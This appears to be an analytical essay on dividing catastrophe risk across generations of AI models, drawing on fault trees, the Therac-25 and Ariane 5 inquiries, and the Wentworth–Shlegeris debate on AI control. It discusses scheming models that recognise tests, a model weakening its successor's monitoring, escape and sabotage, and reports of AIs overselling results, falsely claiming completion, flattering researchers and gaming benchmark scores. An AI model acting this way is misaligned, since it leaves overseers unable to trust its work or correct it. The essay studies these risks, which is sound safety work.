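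These measures depend on the events being independent. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition does not work when components can fail together for a common reason. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show that, if the events are independent, the fall in risk from preventing an event, divided by the event's probability, equals the rise in risk from making it certain, divided by the probability that it doesn't occur. For A's fault, 4.05 / 0.4 and 6.075 / 0.6 both equal 10.125 points, which is Birnbaum's 0.101 before rounding. If an analyst's estimates for a real line of models fail this check, the events are not independent.

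### Risk reduction for each unit of cost

A company with a safety budget wants the largest fall in risk for its money. For a measure that lowers the probability of one event by Δ*qᵢ*, this is

fall in risk per unit of cost = Birnbaum's measure × Δ*qᵢ* / cost

The formula is exact for a single event because the risk in the tree is linear in each probability. It shows why none of the rankings above is enough, since a large share of the risk is no reason to spend money on a stage where it would barely change anything.

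*Reliability Importance Analysis*, a manual from the software company PTC, advises engineers to rank events by Birnbaum's measure if the same effort would lower each event's probability by the same amount. That condition seldom holds. PTC notes elsewhere in its documentation that slightly improving a turbine blade is likely to cost far more than a better O-ring, and that improvements tend to be cheaper early in a component's development. It therefore treats importance measures as a guide to which components to consider. Rausand also recommends calculating a realistic improvement, such as matching the best that anyone currently achieves, instead of assuming a perfect component.

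Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten million dollars would pay for any one of four measures:

| What the money buys | Change in probability | Fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better alignment training for A | 0.4 to 0.3 | 1.01 |
| Better alignment training for C | 0.1 to 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Better screening of what B passes to C | 0.5 to 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Better emergency controls on C | 0.5 to 0.45 | 1.13 |

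The company should choose the screening. Training C better is the worst of the four options, even though C has the largest Shapley value of the three generations and the highest Birnbaum measure of the six events. A list of shares for A, B and C would leave out the screening, because it divides the risk only among the generations where faults begin and assigns none to the links between them.

Dividing the budget in proportion to the shares would be a worse mistake than choosing the wrong measure, because it would send 41% of the money to C's training and 19% to B's regardless of what it could achieve there. The company should instead put each additional sum wherever it would lower the risk most, and recalculate as it goes. The first improvements to a model are probably the cheapest, so returns will fall as spending on it rises. Progress in one place also changes the value of work elsewhere.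 If A were certain to be sound, Birnbaum's measure for C's fresh misalignment would rise from 0.43 to 0.475, because fewer inherited faults would remain to cause the catastrophe without it.

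## How two accident inquiries treated flaws inherited from earlier products

Nobody has yet had to investigate a catastrophe whose causes spanned several generations of AI models, but engineers have investigated accidents in which a product inherited a flaw from an earlier one. Two of these accidents are well documented, and we can apply the three accounts of causation to them. In both, the flaw had been harmless in the earlier product.

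### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with an electron beam or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. No official body investigated the accidents, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files. It has gaps, including the background of the single programmer who wrote the software over several years, about which Leveson and Turner could find out nothing.

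The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 produced X-rays or electrons. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the usual hardware protection. The Therac-20 had circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer, and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state.

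AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset and chose not to duplicate all of the earlier machines' safety hardware. Its engineers adapted the Therac-6's software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines.

A timing fault killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. X-ray treatment needs a much stronger beam than electron treatment, because the electrons have to strike a metal target that turns them into X-rays. In March an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then went back and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the computer was still setting the machine's magnets. The software checked for corrections only during the first part of that wait, so one routine positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the settings for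 X-rays. Nothing in the software compared the two.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre wide. The console showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first patient's treatment, the same operator treated a second patient, who died within a month.

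Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then checked whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students began practising on it, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trips would stop for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment screen caused them, and that the same bug had caused the Tyler deaths. On the Therac-20, protective circuits had kept the beam off every time, so staff had experienced the fault only as a nuisance.

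### Which machine the accounts would name

The Tyler overdoses required both the editing fault and the lack of independent hardware protection. If either had been absent, the patients would have received a normal dose or none, so each generation contributed a but-for cause. It is less clear what would have happened if AECL had written new software instead of adapting the old, since new code could have had dangerous faults of its own.

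The proximate-cause account attributes the harm to the Therac-25. Correcting a typing mistake is ordinary, foreseeable behaviour, so the operator's act would be unlikely to break the chain of causation. AECL's decision to rely on software was the last important design choice before the harm. CGR could argue that carelessness in the original software, which it had developed, risked only a blown fuse, because its own machine had circuits to block the beam.

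A third death is also relevant to the marginal-contribution account. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a different bug. A counter stored in a single byte returned to zero on every 256th pass, and a zero made the program skip its check on the position of the equipment. The operator happened to press "set" when the counter was at zero. Leveson and Turner could not establish which faults caused the other three overdoses.

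If proper hardware protection would have prevented all three of the explained overdoses, each one required both a software fault and the missing protection, so the Shapley value splits each overdose equally between the two. The missing protection then gets 1.5 overdoses, the inherited editing fault gets 1 and the counter fault gets 0.5. If the counter fault was new in the Therac-25, that machine accounts for two thirds of the total and the older software for one third. If the counter fault was also inherited, the split is even.

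The average again includes an order that never happened, in which AECL removes the protection before the software fault appears. In the actual order, the fault came first and added no danger by itself, and all of the danger was added when AECL built a machine without the protection.

### What Leveson and Turner concluded

Leveson and Turner refuse to name one cause, and call it "usually a serious mistake" to do so for any accident. They list four contributing factors:

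- AECL had no procedures for following up every reported incident.
- It was overconfident in its software and removed the hardware interlocks.
- Its software engineering was presumably below an acceptable standard.
- Its risk assessments were unrealistic, and it trusted them too much.

All four concern how AECL developed and supported the Therac-25. The list does not include the presence of the fault in the older software. They do conclude from the reuse that software's long record of safe operation does not carry over to a new system. They write that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

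AECL's responses show why Leveson and Turner thought it dangerous to look for a single cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers blamed a faulty microswitch, although they could not reproduce the failure or find a fault in the switch. They modified the machines and claimed the changes had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Within months a patient in Yakima developed burns, and hospital staff discounted an overdose partly because they believed that claim.

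Four days after the second Tyler overdose, AECL told hospitals to take the cap off the cursor key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration found this inadequate, and more than a year of negotiation followed. The final plan fixed the known bugs and added a circuit that would shut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever the software did, and a device that showed operators the exact position of the equipment. Fixing only the editing bug would not have prevented the 1987 death in Yakima. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but AECL had not yet installed them.

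By the same reasoning, Leveson and Turner recommend that engineers keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and never let one software error be enough to cause a disaster. They also recommend investigating at the first hint of trouble, and recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers don't undo a safeguard by accident. An AI company following this advice would record which external controls had kept model A's fault harmless, and would treat each time those controls stopped A as information about B and C. The blown fuses in Chicago were this kind of information, but nobody connected them with the newer machine until after the deaths.

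### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. Six weeks later an independent board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). Its findings are unusually certain because searchers recovered the guidance units from the wreckage, and engineers could read their memory and reproduce the failure.

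Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, which measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. Part of it converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut itself down after any such error. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

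The calculation that failed was part of a function that aligns the guidance unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad, and it had no purpose in flight. On earlier Arianes, engineers let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that they could halt the countdown in its last few seconds and restart it without a realignment lasting 45 minutes or more. They used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because nobody wanted to alter software that worked.

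The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and this held on Ariane 4. According to the journalist Tim Furniss, the unit had flown on 57 successful launches.

The board's findings can be set out as six decisions, each of which the loss probably depended on.

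| Decision | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Leave the velocity conversion unprotected | Design for Ariane 4 |
| Let the alignment function run after lift-off | Requirement from earlier Arianes |
| Shut a unit down after any software error | Practice across the Ariane programme |
| Keep the alignment function on Ariane 5 | Ariane 5 |
| Leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification | Ariane 5 |
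| Use simulated units, not real ones, in tests of the whole system | Ariane 5 |

By the but-for test, all six are causes, so both generations contributed. The Shapley value gives each cause a sixth of the responsibility, which puts a third on the earlier rockets, half on Ariane 5 and a sixth on a habit common to both. An analyst who lists only two causes, the old software and the new trajectory, gets half each. Because the shares depend so heavily on which causes are listed, neither set of figures deserves much weight.

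The choice of baseline matters more here than it did for the Therac-25. Leaving the conversion unprotected was not a fault on Ariane 4, where the number could never grow too large. A careful Ariane 4 designer might well have made the same choice, so the earlier generation's share could be close to zero if that designer is the baseline. It is probably a little higher, because the board found that nobody had fully analysed which values the variable could reach after lift-off.

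The proximate-cause account again attributes the failure to the newer product, since the later decisions to keep the function and omit the trajectory made the old code dangerous. Attributing it to a company is harder. The supplier of the guidance unit had followed the specification it received, and project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect. Furniss quotes the chairman of the French space agency as saying, "We are all at fault".

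The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system", wording that doesn't mention either generation. It also found the reviews and tests inadequate and called the review process a contributory factor. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, published later that year, Le Lann treated the loss as a case study in system engineering, focusing less on the code than on how the project fitted an old unit into a new rocket.

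Only the first of the board's 14 recommendations deals directly with the inherited function, which the board said should be switched off after lift-off. The others mostly concern how a project should check what it inherits. The board recommended testing the whole system with as much real equipment as possible, putting trajectory data in the specifications, using outside reviewers, and searching all flight software for unstated assumptions about the values it will receive.

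| | Therac-25 (Tyler overdoses) | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both generations | Both generations |
| Proximate cause | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 |
| Shapley value, two causes | Half each | Half each |
| Marginal contribution in historical order | All to the Therac-25 | All to Ariane 5 |
| Investigators' finding | Several factors, all in how AECL developed and supported the Therac-25 | Software errors, with inadequate reviews contributing |
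| Main remedy | Protection independent of the software | Testing inherited equipment under the new conditions |

The investigators come closest to the proximate-cause account when they choose where to direct their remedies, but their reason is different. They wanted a check that would catch the next inherited flaw as well as the one they were investigating, and a check at the handover from one product to the next would do that. In the worked example, too, the money was best spent at the handover from B to C.

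### Latent conditions and active failures

Accident investigators most often describe causes of different ages in terms that come from the psychologist James Reason. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and may lie dormant for years until a local event triggers them. At Chernobyl, the operators who switched off safety systems committed active failures, but earlier decisions made elsewhere also contributed. Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model represents each defence as a slice in a stack, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) counts flawed technological design among the model's latent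 failures, so an inherited flaw fits easily into the model.

Reason allowed that the decisions behind latent conditions may not have been mistakes when people made them. The unprotected conversion on Ariane 4 is a good example. An analyst can therefore say that A "carried" a latent condition without judging whether A's developer was at fault.

The distinction between active and latent failures is less useful for deciding which generation to attribute an accident to. The operator's correction at Tyler triggered the accident, but it was hardly a failure, since the software let her make it. On Ariane 5 there was no active failure, and the board found that nothing in the launch preparations had contributed to the accident. All the human decisions that mattered were latent, and some came from each generation.

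### Probable cause and contributing factors

Aviation investigators often separate the two kinds of cause formally. US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates, and the board's reports usually list contributing factors as well. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The investigators can therefore name a cause without deciding who should pay.

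In practice the probable cause is often the last human act. After an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, the board named the captain's wrong response to a stall warning as the probable cause. It listed the airline's inadequate procedures for managing airspeed in icing conditions as a contributing factor. An inquiry into the case of A, B and C that followed this pattern would probably name C's concealment of the failure as the probable cause and A's habit as a contributing factor.

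This format records the early generation's role, which cruder versions of proximate cause leave out. However, it does not measure how much each factor matters. A contributing factor may be the cheapest thing to fix, or may account for more accidents across an industry than the probable cause does. A company that set its safety budget from only the first sentence of such a report would miss that.

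### Leveson's objection to chains of events

Leveson and Turner observe that if "software error" caused the Therac-25 accidents, engineers can prevent a repetition only by writing perfect software or using none, and neither is sensible. The label "human error" explains little either, because it can apply to virtually every factor in an accident. They argue that preventing accidents requires attending to all the root causes, not just the event that set off one particular accident.

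*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) proposes a replacement based on systems theory, which treats safety as a problem of control. Designers, managers and regulators each impose limits on how a system may behave, and accidents happen when those controls are missing or fail to enforce the limits. The analyst asks why each control seemed adequate to the people responsible for it, and how conditions changed until it no longer was. On this view, the guidance software did what its specification required, so it did not fail. The project had no control that would have compared the old assumptions with the new rocket.

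Analysts also have to choose where to stop tracing a chain of events. After the Hamilton accident, AECL stopped at a microswitch. In 1983, before any of the overdoses, it had drawn a fault tree for the Therac-25 that left out programming errors, on the ground that testing had reduced them. In the same fault tree, it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) notes that an accident model's assumptions shape the analysis and so its results. It classes Reason's Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, although Reason had meant to widen attention beyond the last person to act.

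The main argument for keeping chains is that somebody has to decide what to do first. A complete account of every control at AECL, the hospitals and the regulators would explain the accidents better than the editing bug does, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to treat patients the next morning. Users, regulators and AECL also had to rank their options, and at a meeting in March 1987 they went through all six accidents and agreed on a prioritised list of changes.

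Leveson and Turner criticize AECL's later safety study for using one generic failure rate for every kind of software error, which they compare to giving every possible fault in a car the same rate. But they agree with the study that fault trees are useful for showing which combinations of failures lead to harm and how important each is relative to the others. The Ariane board likewise traced the chain of causes backward from the explosion, and several of its recommendations would each break a link in that chain.

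A reasonable compromise is to use the chain to compare measures and Leveson's approach to check what the chain omits. Fixing the Tyler bug would have prevented two of the three explained overdoses. Independent hardware protection would have prevented all three, and perhaps the unexplained ones too, because it didn't depend on predicting the next bug. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) recommends interlocks, monitoring and simpler designs over adding spare components. Ariane 5 illustrates the problem with spares, since its reserve unit had the same software and was the first to fail. Hardware protection has become less independent since the 1980s, though. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

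### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

AECL's engineers and the Ariane project chose to reuse old software. That software could not influence the choice or the tests, and it behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. A model that helps to train its successor, however, can influence both the training and the tests.

Copying also left the flaws intact. Borger could find the Tyler bug in the Therac-20 because it shared the faulty code with the Therac-25, and the Ariane engineers could rerun the guidance software and reproduce the failure. But when model B trains model C, a fault may weaken, change form or disappear, and retraining C with a different random seed may not reproduce it. Investigators might therefore find a fault in C and nothing similar in A, even if A was the source.

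The Ariane board's main remedy, testing with the rocket's real trajectory, is weaker for a model that is scheming against its developers. Such a test would have exposed Ariane 5's overflow, because the conversion fails every time the number is too large. A scheming model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Its clean record would be even worse evidence than the 57 successful launches, which at least showed how the unit behaved on Ariane 4.

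People also removed the protection from the Therac-25, so the flaw and the missing protection came from different sources, and the Shapley value could divide responsibility for the Tyler overdoses between them. If a company lets B write C's monitoring software, or advise on how much supervision C needs, B could both pass on the fault and weaken the defence against it. B might then be the source of both, and the fault tree would be wrong to treat transmission and the failure to stop C as independent events.

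## When the earlier generation's fault is a failure to align its successor

The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 each inherited a flaw from an earlier product. An early AI model can also contribute to a later catastrophe without passing on a flaw. Suppose a company asks model B to work out how to train its successor, model C, safely. B has no hidden goals, but its research is poor and only looks sound. The company uses B's training method, and C becomes misaligned because the method was wrong.

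If B fails to align C, the fault tree for A, B and C counts the failure as fresh misalignment in C. Suppose A's poor research accounts for half the chance of fresh misalignment in B, and B's poor research accounts for half the chance in C. Sound research would have cut each chance from 10% to 5% and the risk of catastrophe from 11.3% to 8.2%. The tree attributes those 3.1 points to B and C, although the failures occurred in A's and B's research.

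### A late harm with an early cause

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) criticises research that aims to stop early AI systems from causing a catastrophe if they are scheming. His criticism rests on where he thinks the risk lies. He simplifies AI development into two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. The second is superintelligence, which is far more capable. He expects it to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody solves some hard technical problems before building it. Nobody knows how to solve them, so the hope is that the early AI will.

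Wentworth thinks the typical path to disaster begins when an early AI fails to align its successor. A company asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that only looks fine at first glance. The company can't check the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. Its alignment team, which has only worked on weaker systems, accepts the answer. The company then lets its AI improve itself, and by the time anybody sees the mistake, it is too late.

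He writes that we mostly don't die of early AI and that stronger AI is what kills us, which places the harm at the late stage. He also writes that the big failure of early AI is that it doesn't solve the alignment problems of stronger AI, which places the cause at the early stage. Someone who remembered only the first claim might conclude that early models need little attention, when his argument depends on how well they do their research.

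The same holds when Wentworth adds more stages. The last generation before superintelligence has to work out how to align it. The generation before that has to make the last one safe and get it to solve that problem, and so on back to the first transformative AI and the people who build it. Each generation could therefore be harmless itself and still fail at its most important job, aligning its successor.

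In a footnote, Wentworth explains why other researchers' forecasts look lower than his. He hears many of them put the chance of doom between 2% and 20%, because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for that event, but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. In fault-tree terms, he and they are estimating the probability of different top events, so their numbers don't conflict.

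He also describes variants of his story, and they differ in whether the early model is to blame.

| Variant | Who fails |
|---|---|
| The company never asks its AI to work on the later problem | The company's leaders |
| Leaders want alignment research mainly for appearances | The company's leaders |
| The team finds an answer, but the company uses a simplified version that doesn't work | The company as an organisation |
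| The AI flatters the team by arguing that its favourite ideas will work | The AI, and the team that believes it |
| A researcher tests whether the AI is solving hard problems, but the test measures something else | The researcher |

In the first three variants, better research by the early model might have changed nothing, in which case the model would not count as a cause under the but-for test. One commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that companies and regulators can act on knowledge much more easily once a field is well understood, as electrical engineering is.

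### What Wentworth and Shlegeris leave open

Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a leading proponent of the work Wentworth criticises, replied that the post was a reasonable account of the main limitations, but he was unconvinced that the work should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He mainly argued that it is robustly good to prevent early AIs from succeeding at extreme subversion, such as escaping or massively sabotaging research.

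Shlegeris acknowledged that he had not justified a numerical estimate in detail. Doing so would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AIs might force developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise not have built. In that case the early model's scheming would be a cause of the deaths, even though the late model did the killing and no poor research was involved.

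About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but not debated it. He expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth said that he had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's view and that Shlegeris had not answered the core of his. They have therefore not settled how much risk the early stage itself poses.

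Slop and scheming may also be hard to separate. A participant in the discussion suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it were scheming. Wentworth replied that they probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for that to be the main issue. If he is wrong, an investigator who found that C's training was based on bad advice from B would still have to ask whether B gave it on purpose.

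### Evidence about AI systems as alignment researchers

Wentworth expects AI to produce impressive results in other sciences but slop in alignment, because alignment research is harder to check. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the evaluator prefers, and where checking is hard, evaluators make predictable mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. He points out that AI already does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check.

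Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience and not a measurement, but the behavior fits Wentworth's mechanism and doesn't require a plan to seize power.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a company that uses AI agents to build a safety case for each new generation of agents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. The paper argues that this kind of research is hard to supervise, so it will contain undetected systematic errors whether people or agents do it. Agents make the problem worse because they share weights, training and data, and so tend to make the same mistakes. The company could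 become convinced that an egregiously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of its research agents tried to deceive it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In its experiments, AI agents devised post-training methods to reduce known faults such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The best of their methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

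The humans submitted one idea each and could not refine it against results, so the comparison favours the agents. More importantly, benchmarks fixed in advance decided whether a method worked. The study contrasts this with tasks where flawed human judgement lets an automated researcher's errors through. Even with benchmarks, some agents tried to game the scoring, such as by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a lucky result. The experiments are good evidence that A could help remove a fault the company already knows how to measure in B, but they offer much less reassurance about faults nobody has thought to test for.

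### The first generation trusted with the work

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if people deferred to AIs, meaning that they let AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, along with managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

He hopes the first AIs will not have to be perfect. If they were aligned, wise and competent enough, they would make their successors more so, and those would do the same for the next generation. He calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says it is unclear how it works, how easily AIs could get into it and whether it is real.

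Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. The estimate leaves out some of the hardest problems, because he assumes for most of the discussion that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of the AIs' behaviour highly misleading.

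The estimate assumes a good start, so it excludes the risk from a bad one, which could be much of the total. If a good start had a 50% chance and a bad start always ended in disaster, the total chance of disaster would be 55%, with 50 points from bad starts and 5 from everything afterwards. Under the same assumption about bad starts, most of the risk would lie at the start unless the chance of a good one exceeded about 91%. These numbers are illustrative, and Greenblatt gives no probability for the start. He guesses that the main difficulty is getting AIs that can safely match top human experts for any reasonable period, such as a month, rather than extending that period to a decade.

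In a basin, the first generation's quality can decide the outcome no matter how many generations follow, because good successors get better and bad ones may not recover. In the worked example, by contrast, A's influence on later generations more than halves at every step. An analyst who thinks a basin exists should therefore not use a tree with a fixed chance of fresh misalignment in each generation, because that would give the first generation too little weight.

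The first generation that matters here is the first one people trust with the work, which may not be the first to become misaligned or to help with training. Greenblatt expects trust to grow gradually. People might let AIs handle alignment research while still making the strategic decisions themselves, so the critical generation could differ from task to task. He would hand work over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to be scheming.

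*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers a similar hope. In one of its optimistic stories, people create a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which then resolves the remaining alignment problems. Wentworth's pessimistic story has the same structure, except that the early model does not do its job well.

### When a failure to act counts as a cause

When B gives the company bad alignment research, it fails to find a method that would have kept C aligned, which is an omission. It also gives the company a convincing reason to go ahead, which is an act. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes.

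*The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) introduces the puzzle with Anna, who doesn't water her plant. The plant dies, and it seems natural to say that her failure to water it caused its death. But many philosophers think that causes are events, and a failure to act doesn't look like one. David Armstrong concluded that only positive factors drive what happens in nature. Hart and Honoré, who proposed the theory of intervening acts, thought that "she did not water it" describes what she did instead by contrasting it with watering. If she went for a stroll, the stroll could be the cause.

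Another problem with counting omissions as causes is that there are far too many of them. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, argues that unless causation depends partly on norms, either no omission is a cause or far more are than anyone would accept. In her later example, Abigail goes on holiday and her neighbour Byron promises to water her plant. He doesn't, and it dies. Another neighbour, Chris, doesn't water it either, but it would be odd to say he killed it. The only relevant difference between them is Byron's promise.

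Similarly, every researcher and model in the world failed to solve the alignment of C. B's failure stands out because the company gave B the job and relied on the result. If nobody had asked A to work on the problem, A would be in Chris's position. This standard also limits how we can fault B. If the problem was beyond any researcher, human or artificial, nobody could reasonably have expected B to solve it, so its failure was normal, but its convincing claim to have solved the problem was abnormal.

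*Absence and Abnormality* argues that cases of "double prevention", in which one event stops something that would have prevented another, are counterexamples to two influential versions of this appeal to norms. In an example from the Stanford encyclopedia, Pam releases the catch holding back a catapult, and a rock flies through a window. She only removed what was preventing the launch, yet it seems clear that she caused the window to break. B's research may work the same way, since the company's doubts were holding back C's training and B's assurances removed them. If so, B can be a cause of the catastrophe even if nobody could have solved the problem it was given.

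Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, propose to understand omissions through contrastive explanation, which asks why one thing happened rather than another. The choice of contrast can change the answer. In the encyclopedia's example, smoking a pack a day rather than not smoking may have caused Paul's lung cancer, but smoking one pack a day rather than two did not. The contrast is the same thing as the baseline in a risk analysis, so whether B's poor research caused the catastrophe, and how much it contributed, depends on what the analyst supposes B would have done instead.

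The worked example shows how much this matters. With B's actual research, C has a 10% chance of fresh misalignment and the total risk is 11.3%. These figures and the alternatives in the table are invented.

| Baseline | C's chance of fresh misalignment | Total risk | What B's actual research adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B does no research, and people do a slightly worse job | 12% | 12.16% | −0.86 |
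| B does what a careful expert would have done | 8% | 10.44% | +0.86 |
| B solves the problem completely | 0% | 7% | +4.3 |
| B reports that it has failed, and the company abandons C half the time | 10% | 5.65% | +5.65 |

B's research reduced the risk relative to the first baseline but doubled it relative to the last. The first baseline is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to use AI researchers at all. Wentworth's story is closest to the last row, because its danger comes from false confidence. The 5.65 points would be lower if a rival built a similar model after the company abandoned C.

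### A two-phase model of the risk

A commenter on Wentworth's post put numbers on his two stages. The commenter assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe in the early phase and, for a world that survives it, a 99% chance in the later one. People survive only if both phases go well:

survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%

The total risk is therefore 99.1%. Eliminating the early risk would lower it to 99.0% and raise the chance of survival from 0.9% to 1%, a relative increase of one ninth. The absolute gain of 0.1 percentage points is the right measure for comparing projects. In a world of eight billion people, it amounts to eight million expected lives.

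The commenter then supposed that a billion dollars could either halve the early risk or cut the later risk from 99% to 98%.

| Measure | Early risk | Later risk | Survival | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 99% | 0.9% | |
| Halve the early risk | 5% | 99% | 0.95% | 0.05 |
| Reduce the later risk | 10% | 98% | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| Both | 5% | 98% | 1.9% | 1 |

The commenter thought that both were good value and that the model was therefore not really an argument against work on the early phase. That is reasonable for a funder who can afford both, but one with only one billion dollars should spend it on the later risk, where the gain is 18 times as large. The numbers therefore support Wentworth about priorities. The table also shows that each measure is worth more when the other is taken too. Halving the early risk is worth 0.05 points alone and 0.1 once the later risk has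 fallen, because surviving the early phase matters more when there is a better chance of surviving what follows.

A court that relied on these numbers would reach a very misleading answer. In 1987 the House of Lords considered the case of a boy whose hospital had failed to diagnose a hip injury for five days. He would have had a 75% chance of permanent disability even with a correct diagnosis, and the delay made it certain. The Lords rejected the claim that a patient can sue for losing a chance of recovery. Under that rule, a developer whose careless research left the later risk at 99% instead of 98% would not be treated as having caused any harm, although careful research would have doubled everyone's chance of survival.

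The split of the 99.1% between the two phases is similarly lopsided. An early catastrophe accounts for 10 percentage points and a later one for 89.1, since the later phase happens only if people survive the early one. The Shapley value is 5.05 points for the early phase and 94.05 for the later one. Making only the early phase safe would lower the risk by 0.1 points, because a catastrophe would nearly always follow in the later phase.

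None of these divisions shows how early AI affected the later risk. Suppose good alignment research by the early models would have reduced the later risk from 99% to 50%. Their failure to do it adds 0.9 × (99 − 50) = 44.1 percentage points to the 10 points from catastrophes in the early phase. The early phase would then account for more than half of the total risk, even though no probability in the original model has changed. This result depends on the 50% baseline. Someone who thinks no early model could have reduced the later risk below 99% would not attribute the 44.1 points to the early phase.

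The model therefore supports spending on the later risk, but that doesn't mean researchers should wait for later models. Researchers have to reduce that risk before anybody builds a superintelligence, and on Wentworth's account early AI will do much of the work. A developer persuaded by him would prioritize finding out whether early models can do research that nobody can test directly, and keeping people from accepting that research too readily.

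The preference for reducing the later risk depends on several assumptions. The commenter assumed that the two kinds of research were equally neglected and tractable, so that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving either phase. Another commenter thought that large advances in alignment would be more valuable but also harder to achieve. If reducing the later risk by one point cost more than 18 times as much as halving the early risk, spending on the early phase would be more cost-effective.

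The result depends even more on the assumed 99% risk in the later phase. If that risk were 20%, the initial chance of survival would be 72%. Halving the early risk would add about 4 percentage points, and doubling the odds of surviving the later phase would add 8, so the advantage of working on the later phase would shrink from 18 times to about two. If both risks were 10%, the same spending would help equally in either phase. People who disagree about whether to work on early scheming may therefore disagree mostly about how risky superintelligence is.

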